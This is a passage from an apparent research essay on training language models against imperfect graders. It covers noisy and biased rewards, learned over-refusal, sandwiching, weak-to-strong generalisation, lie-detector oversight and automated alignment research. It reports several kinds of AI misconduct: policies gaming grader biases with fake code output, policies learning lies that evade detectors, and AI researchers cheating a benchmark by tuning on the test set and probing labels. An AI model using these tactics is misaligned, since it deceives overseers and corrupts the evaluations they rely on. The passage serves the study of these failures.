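Zhu and Kang (2026) tested that case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used a dataset that was supposed to be labelled with a model's own wrong answers. Earlier researchers had found it almost as good for training as correct labels, but at least 16% of the "wrong" labels were right. After Zhu and Kang removed these, training on the dataset gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on clean data, and no higher than rewarding the policy for putting its final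 answer in a box. Human mistakes did similar damage in a dataset for training models to write database queries. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of its 600 examples, and models trained on the uncorrected version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate.

If a developer knows *t* and *f*, arithmetic can undo random errors on average:

corrected reward = (reward − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

If the grader accepts 90% of correct answers (*t* = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.3), the correction gives an accepted answer a reward of 1.17 and a rejected one −0.5, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. In one test, the grader rejected 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others. Training without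 the correction lowered a small model's average maths score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with it raised the score to 31.2%.

That improvement is surprisingly large, because *t* − *f* was positive for every format, so uncorrected training should have helped. Other training settings may have contributed. On the wrong labels that Zhu and Kang used, a related correction didn't help even when they supplied the true error rate.

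### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the question or answer. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. With a perfect grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Grader's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes, at moderate rates | Slower learning |
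| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, as the policy drops the format |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts near misses | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

The policies learned to avoid the wrongful rejections. When the grader rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, learned to repeat words, which made the language detector misidentify the language.

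The two trigger words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. Answers that began with "Certainly" usually contained sound arithmetic. To use the word "python", the policy wrote imitation code and made up the code's output, so rewarding the word also rewarded bad arithmetic.

A grader with a lower error rate could produce a less accurate policy. When the researchers halved the range of near misses, so that the grader accepted only those on one side of the right answer, final accuracy was lower than with the full range. The full range, unlike the one-sided range, had not pushed the policy towards overestimates or underestimates.

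### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

These patterns were all in the answers, but a grader's errors can also concern particular kinds of question, and *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied what happens when they do. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. In each run, they trained the model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

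Grader errors about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen so that no pattern connected them. After the policy was trained against it, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions. The policy had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted for each training question. With the model graders, about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

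Accurate verdicts also had little effect on answers to new questions. As a baseline, the researchers sampled the untrained model 32 times per question and counted it as abstaining where its answers agreed least. On a scale of 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it. Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrected about one in a hundred answers to new questions. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives, and facts about one question seldom help with another.

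When a grader repeatedly rejected answers to one kind of question, the effect did spread. The open graders were too lenient to teach abstention, so the researchers raised the acceptance threshold until each accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The Qwen grader then rejected any answer it rated less than about 98% likely to be right, including "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated 96% likely.

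This grader rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it could name before, none of which were in the training set. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had not erased most of those answers.

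To test whether the 12 verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance copied another grader's rejections, changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers, and trained the models again.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former capitals refused, Llama | Former capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The scoring may explain why four rejections were enough for Llama. Its training set had 17 questions about former capitals, and it got 12 right. If the grader rejected none of those 12, always answering would earn about 12/17, or 0.71 per question. If the grader rejected four, always answering would earn about 8/17, or 0.47, which is less than the 0.5 for saying "I don't know".

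Each figure in the table averages only two runs, and Llama's two runs with no rejections gave 9% and 54%. But every run with all 12 rejected was worse than every run with none rejected. When the copied grader was lenient enough to accept as many answers as the answer key did, the same edit raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

The trained models also treated former and present-day states more differently than their graders did. One grader rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained with that grader refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

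Accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. Models trained with the strict graders refused to answer 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for models that abstained equally often after training with random rejections. But the refusals after strict grading were concentrated on a few kinds of question. Another affected kind was questions about which country something was in. Of the new questions of this kind that Llama had answered reliably, it refused 83% after training with the strict graders, 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

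Random rejections are more dangerous here than in the arithmetic experiments because the policy can earn a reward by not answering. On one dataset, the answer key rejected 37–39% of right answers, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Training on the model's own vote

Because so little of a grader's knowledge carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no knowledge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 samples gave the same answer, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This is a majority-vote reward with the option to abstain and votes that stay fixed during training.

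Across six combinations of model and dataset, this scored 0.2 points below the answer key on average, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The trained models refused only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they knew.

In one combination it scored 3.4 points lower, because Qwen was overconfident. Even when 28 of its 32 answers agreed, that answer was wrong more than half the time. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 restored the score, but choosing the threshold requires a small labelled sample. Better graders still beat the model's own vote, Sonnet by 2.0 points and a grader that could see the reference answer by 3.1.

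The setting favours this result, because knowing one capital doesn't help a model name another. A knowledgeable grader might teach much more in maths, where a method learned on one problem can solve many. The main models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the answers were a few words long, and a KL penalty kept the models close to their starting point. Both lost categories came from the same dataset. The researchers tried one task about refusing requests, but the graders' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs outside factual questions.

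### Why a panel can share its members' mistakes

A panel of graders, like an ensemble of reward models, helps only if its members make different mistakes. If nine graders each err independently 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Weighting the votes to allow for shared errors closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

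Using models from different companies does not reliably solve this problem. *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reported that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. Yue and Vance's study used four graders, each from a different laboratory. When one grader rejected a correct answer about a well-known subject, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

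They then trained both models on the majority verdict of all five open graders, again accepting only 35% of answers. The panel distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did. But it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers about former capitals, and the trained models refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

Strictness explains part of this. About 83% of Llama's original answers were right, so any grader that accepts only 35% must reject at least 58% of the right ones. A more lenient version of the panel rejected only two to four of the 12, but the researchers did not train a model with it. A panel may therefore be useful if it lets the developer grade more leniently, but not if its members all reject the same answers.

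### Length, position, authorship and values

A policy can easily inherit a bias towards long answers, because length is visible in every answer. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted 80% of wrong answers with at least five words, and its preference for longer answers carried over to new questions in all eight runs. The effect was 67% as large on new questions as on training questions, compared with about 1% for errors without a pattern.

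A model can benefit from inheriting a grader's style. Training with one of the open graders led Llama to answer in full sentences, and a third of its previously wrong answers on one dataset became right. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which counted a longer answer as right if it contained an accepted phrase.

Position bias should be less harmful if the developer randomises the order of the answers. The policy can't control whether its answer comes first, so the bias acts like random noise and reduces *t* − *f*. Self-preference partly cancels out if the policy and grader are versions of the same model and every answer in the group gets the same undeserved bonus. It matters more when only some answers resemble the grader's own writing, because training will then favour that style over quality.

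A policy may learn to exploit only some of its grader's biases. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave graders eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 updates, and never exploited the other two.

A grader's preferences about the world can also affect its scores. For *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked coding agents to grade text responses that were labelled with the names of different models but had all been written by one model. Every agent gave higher scores to responses labelled as the work of more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Code also scored responses labelled Claude Opus 3 above those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced them. Instructing them to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude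 Code but not in Codex.

Removing the names is a simpler fix, but it doesn't work when the question is about something the model favours. When a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic than if it was in OpenAI. These biases were often small, and the tests did not involve training a policy on the resulting scores. But the policy can recognise from the question when a preference about a subject applies, as it can with the repeated rejections of former capitals.

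## Can a grader be trusted on work that no human can check?

Developers most need a grader for work that no human can check, but they can't measure its accuracy there because they have no gold standard to compare it with. Suppose a grader agrees with experts on 95% of the proofs that experts can check. On proofs beyond any expert, it might be right 95% of the time or 50%, and no test the developer can run would distinguish the two. A developer who trusts the grader on those proofs is making an assumption about how it behaves on work where it can't be tested.

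Researchers study such assumptions on tasks for which they have a gold standard. They supervise a model without the standard, then use it to check how well the supervision worked.

### Sandwiching

In sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, the gold standard is an expert's judgement. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of a non-expert and that of an expert. An experiment might work as follows:

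1. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than non-experts but that experts can mark, such as reviewing contracts.
2. Non-experts supervise the model, with help from a critic, a debate or some other method under test.
3. Experts, who have taken no part so far, mark the results.

If law students agree with lawyers on 60% of contract reviews when working alone and on 80% with a critic's help, the critic is useful for that task. The debates about a story had a similar design, except that the judge lacked access to the text rather than expertise.

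The design can't show whether the method would still work with the lawyers as supervisors and a model that knows more law than they do. If all lawyers share a mistake, it gets marked as correct. The model has also read much legal writing by experts, so drawing the right answer out of it may be easier than drawing out knowledge that no person has. Carlsmith, writing in 2025 about how to automate AI alignment research, doubts that AI assistance could help average crowdworkers evaluate new research in string theory. If that doubt is right, success with a modest gap in knowledge is weak evidence that the method would work with a large one.

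### Weak teachers and stronger students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with models, which makes the experiment cheap to repeat. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

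PGR = (student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's score)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student is right 70% of the time and the ceiling is 85%, the student has closed 10 of the 25 points between the weak model and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.4. A student that only imitates its teacher gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers gets 1.

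A student model can outperform its teacher because it may already be able to do the task. A large model can already recognise a favourable film review fairly well, so the labels only have to show it that this is the task. The teacher's mistakes can also be hard to copy. Larger students reproduced fewer of them than smaller students did, even though the training rewarded copying.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by simple training |
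|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when the teacher was close to the student |
| Choosing the reply that people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

The method did worst on the last task, reward modelling, which is how graders are trained. If the teacher's accuracy were 65% and the ceiling were 75%, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the student to 66%. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, because it had begun to learn the teacher's mistakes.

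On the language tasks, adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidently disagreeing with its teacher raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and the largest student. No technique worked everywhere. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than the students in their experiments imitated a small model's mistakes, because future models will have learned a great deal about how people judge things.

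### AI researchers take on the problem

The weak result for reward modelling came from models of the GPT-4 generation, and a later study improved on it greatly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy worked in its own sandbox, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the main task was again to choose the better of two chat replies.

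Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI researchers reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. They did better when each started with a different research direction, even a vague one, and worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence to weigh against the student's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A, and the method estimates that the teacher is right 65% of the time on examples like this one. The untrained student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives:

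(0.65 × 0.2) ÷ (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8) = 0.32

The training label therefore leans towards B, against the teacher. Training on the new labels improves the student's judgements, which the method then uses to re-estimate the teacher's reliability.

This method works only if the student model's own preferences are informative. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They think the model's initial preferences, as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, calls this the most effective method, but the full account shows that another method scored higher.

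The researchers also tested two of the chat methods on maths and coding. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, the latter about twice the human-tuned result. The other had a PGR of 0.75 in maths but made performance worse in coding, where the student's judgements before training were poor.

The figure of 0.97 is probably too high. The AI researchers could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. They also cheated in ways that none of the human authors had predicted. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. In maths, one ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each problem, and in coding some ran the programs to see which worked. Anthropic says it disqualified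 such entries. The results in maths and coding are better evidence that the methods work, but the study measured only how accurately the student judged answers. It didn't include training a policy against the student, so nobody knows how quickly a policy would find the student's mistakes.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Another approach is to train a grader on problems that people can check, so that the labels are reliable, and then use it on harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), researchers trained a grader on easy maths problems, then used it to choose among a model's answers to harder problems or to supply the reward for training. This could work because a hard problem often has more steps than an easy one, with each step no harder to judge.

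It should work less well when the steps are unfamiliar. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained and tested models at different levels. The benefit of training shrank significantly as the gap between the training and test levels grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every training method improved results on problems more complex than any in the training data, but accuracy still declined as complexity rose. Both papers tested models that answer questions, not graders, but there is no obvious reason why graders would be different.

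A developer can measure the decline by training a grader on easy problems and testing it on the hardest ones that people can still check. For harder problems, the developer has to extrapolate the trend. Rahman and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require answers to those problems. In their experiments, models whose training reward quickly stopped rising tended to have memorised answers, and their written reasoning didn't justify their answers.

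Developers, including Moonshot with Kimi K2's critic, also hope that training on checkable subjects will carry over to subjects with no right answer. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) offers some support for this. Reinforcement learning on maths problems with known answers raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 26.5 to 64.2. Fine-tuning the model on worked maths solutions instead left its score at 25.5. But the model started without any training as an assistant, so reinforcement learning may mostly have drawn out abilities it already had. Its score on GPQA, the hard science questions, stayed at 43.4. Arena-Hard also uses a language model as its judge, and other policies have learned to fool it.

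### Lie detectors

If a model knows that its answer is false, there may be signs of this in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a way of using such signs when labelling training data. They call it Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD):

1. Trusted, expensive labellers mark a small share of the answers (5% in most experiments) as truthful or deceptive.
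2. A simple classifier learns to tell the two apart from the activations in the model's middle layer.
3. The classifier checks the remaining answers. Suspicious ones go to the expensive labellers and the rest to cheap ones, whom a good lie can fool.
4. The developer trains a policy on the resulting preferences.

The researchers simulated the labellers with a formula that gave the truth 1 point, a lie the detector caught −1 and a lie it missed 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores mean that labellers prefer a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie to the truth 12% of the time.

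Even if a detector catches 70% of lies, a policy can gain by lying if it learns to write only the kind of lie the detector misses. A caught lie loses 1 point and a missed lie earns 2, so such a policy earns 2 points every time, although the average lie earns 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 points. The table shows how often three trained policies lied.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies told after training |
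|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The policy doesn't generate answers during training, so it has little chance to learn what fools the detector. GRPO trains the policy on answers it generates, which gives it many chances to learn this. When the detection rate was below about 70%, the policies trained with GRPO lied in most of their answers.

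With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak KL penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The penalty helped because it kept the model close to the original, which was mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches over 90% of lies, staying close to an honest starting model, preferring methods like DPO, and keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has learned to evade the first.

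Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models and a GRPO-like algorithm. They held the KL divergence near a fixed value to make the sizes comparable. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The opposite result was possible, because larger reward models could also be better at learning which lies the cheap labellers like. The larger models did better partly because they lied less before reinforcement learning began. The study includes few runs at the largest size, but the trend holds without them when the detector catches at least 80% of lies.

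The method became impractical when the detector's training data didn't match the task. The table shows how many honest answers each detector wrongly flagged when set to catch 90% of lies.

| Detector's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK, a different set of lies | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple true and false facts | 14% | Over 30% |

Out of 100,000 honest answers, the expensive labellers would have to review 300 false alarms in the best case and at least 43,000 in the worst. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a developer can reject every flagged answer without this review and end up with about the same amount of undetected lying. That saves money, but the developer still needs trustworthy labels for the detector, and there are no such labels for work that nobody can check.

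Every lie in these experiments contradicted information in the conversation, so a careful reader could have caught it. Neither study tests the harder case of a lie about information that only the model has. Lie detectors are a promising way to catch dishonesty, but they can't catch honest mistakes, so they can't establish that an answer is correct.

### Where optimisation leaves the mistakes

Some researchers hope AI systems will do much of the work of making later systems safe, and that work would need grading. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the plan could fail even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Much of this research has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

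For example, suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious flaws and 10% of subtle ones, and training removes nine-tenths of the obvious flaws.

| Flaws in a batch of research | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90 | 9 |
| Subtle | 10 | 10 |
| Caught by reviewers | 82 | 9 |
| Missed by reviewers | 18 | 10 |

The research has improved, but by much less than the reviewers would think. The number of flaws they catch falls by 89%, while the number they miss falls by only 45%. If training raised the number of subtle flaws to 30, because overstated conclusions win approval, reviewers would catch only 11 flaws and miss 28, which is more than they missed before training.

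Combining the results is also a problem, because they may share errors. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If one assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten studies would be wrong without it, that chance is at least one in ten. AI systems that do research and share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions and mistakes too. The paper adds that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another. Other sciences correct such errors by trying again, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

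Leike, who worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 weak-to-strong studies, had given the best reply a few months earlier in *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that people need only an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. They can read and understand its work because it is in their own field. That AI can then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, so people don't have to grade a superintelligence's work themselves. Much of the research also has measurable results, such as PGR or the outcome of an automated audit for bad behaviour. For the rest, developers could have models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

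Carlsmith similarly proposes that AI first automate the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Much of that research would go into better ways of evaluating the rest.

There is now some evidence for the measurable part. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for methods from experienced human researchers. The comparison is uneven, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and Claude's figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues chose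 these problems because benchmarks for them already existed, and they contrast these problems with the hard-to-check research that the Institute's paper is about.

Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on that kind of research in 2025, despite working on it for much of the year. A reader commenting on his post adds that judgement calls occur throughout the work, so people can't set them aside as separate tasks to check. An AI that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. Having copies of the same model replicate the work doesn't help much, because they are likely to make the same choices.

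The reply is convincing for research whose results people can measure, which could be a large share of the total. But somebody still has to decide whether the measurements show that a model is safe, and neither generalisation nor assisted oversight has yet proved reliable for that decision. The Institute's paper suggests some experiments that would help. In one, AIs would continue human research projects that finished after the AIs' training data ends, so that the right conclusions are known but the AIs haven't read them. In another, one team would hide errors in a set of research papers and a second team would look for them with AI assistance. This would measure how many errors reviewers miss, at least of the kinds the first team thinks to plant.
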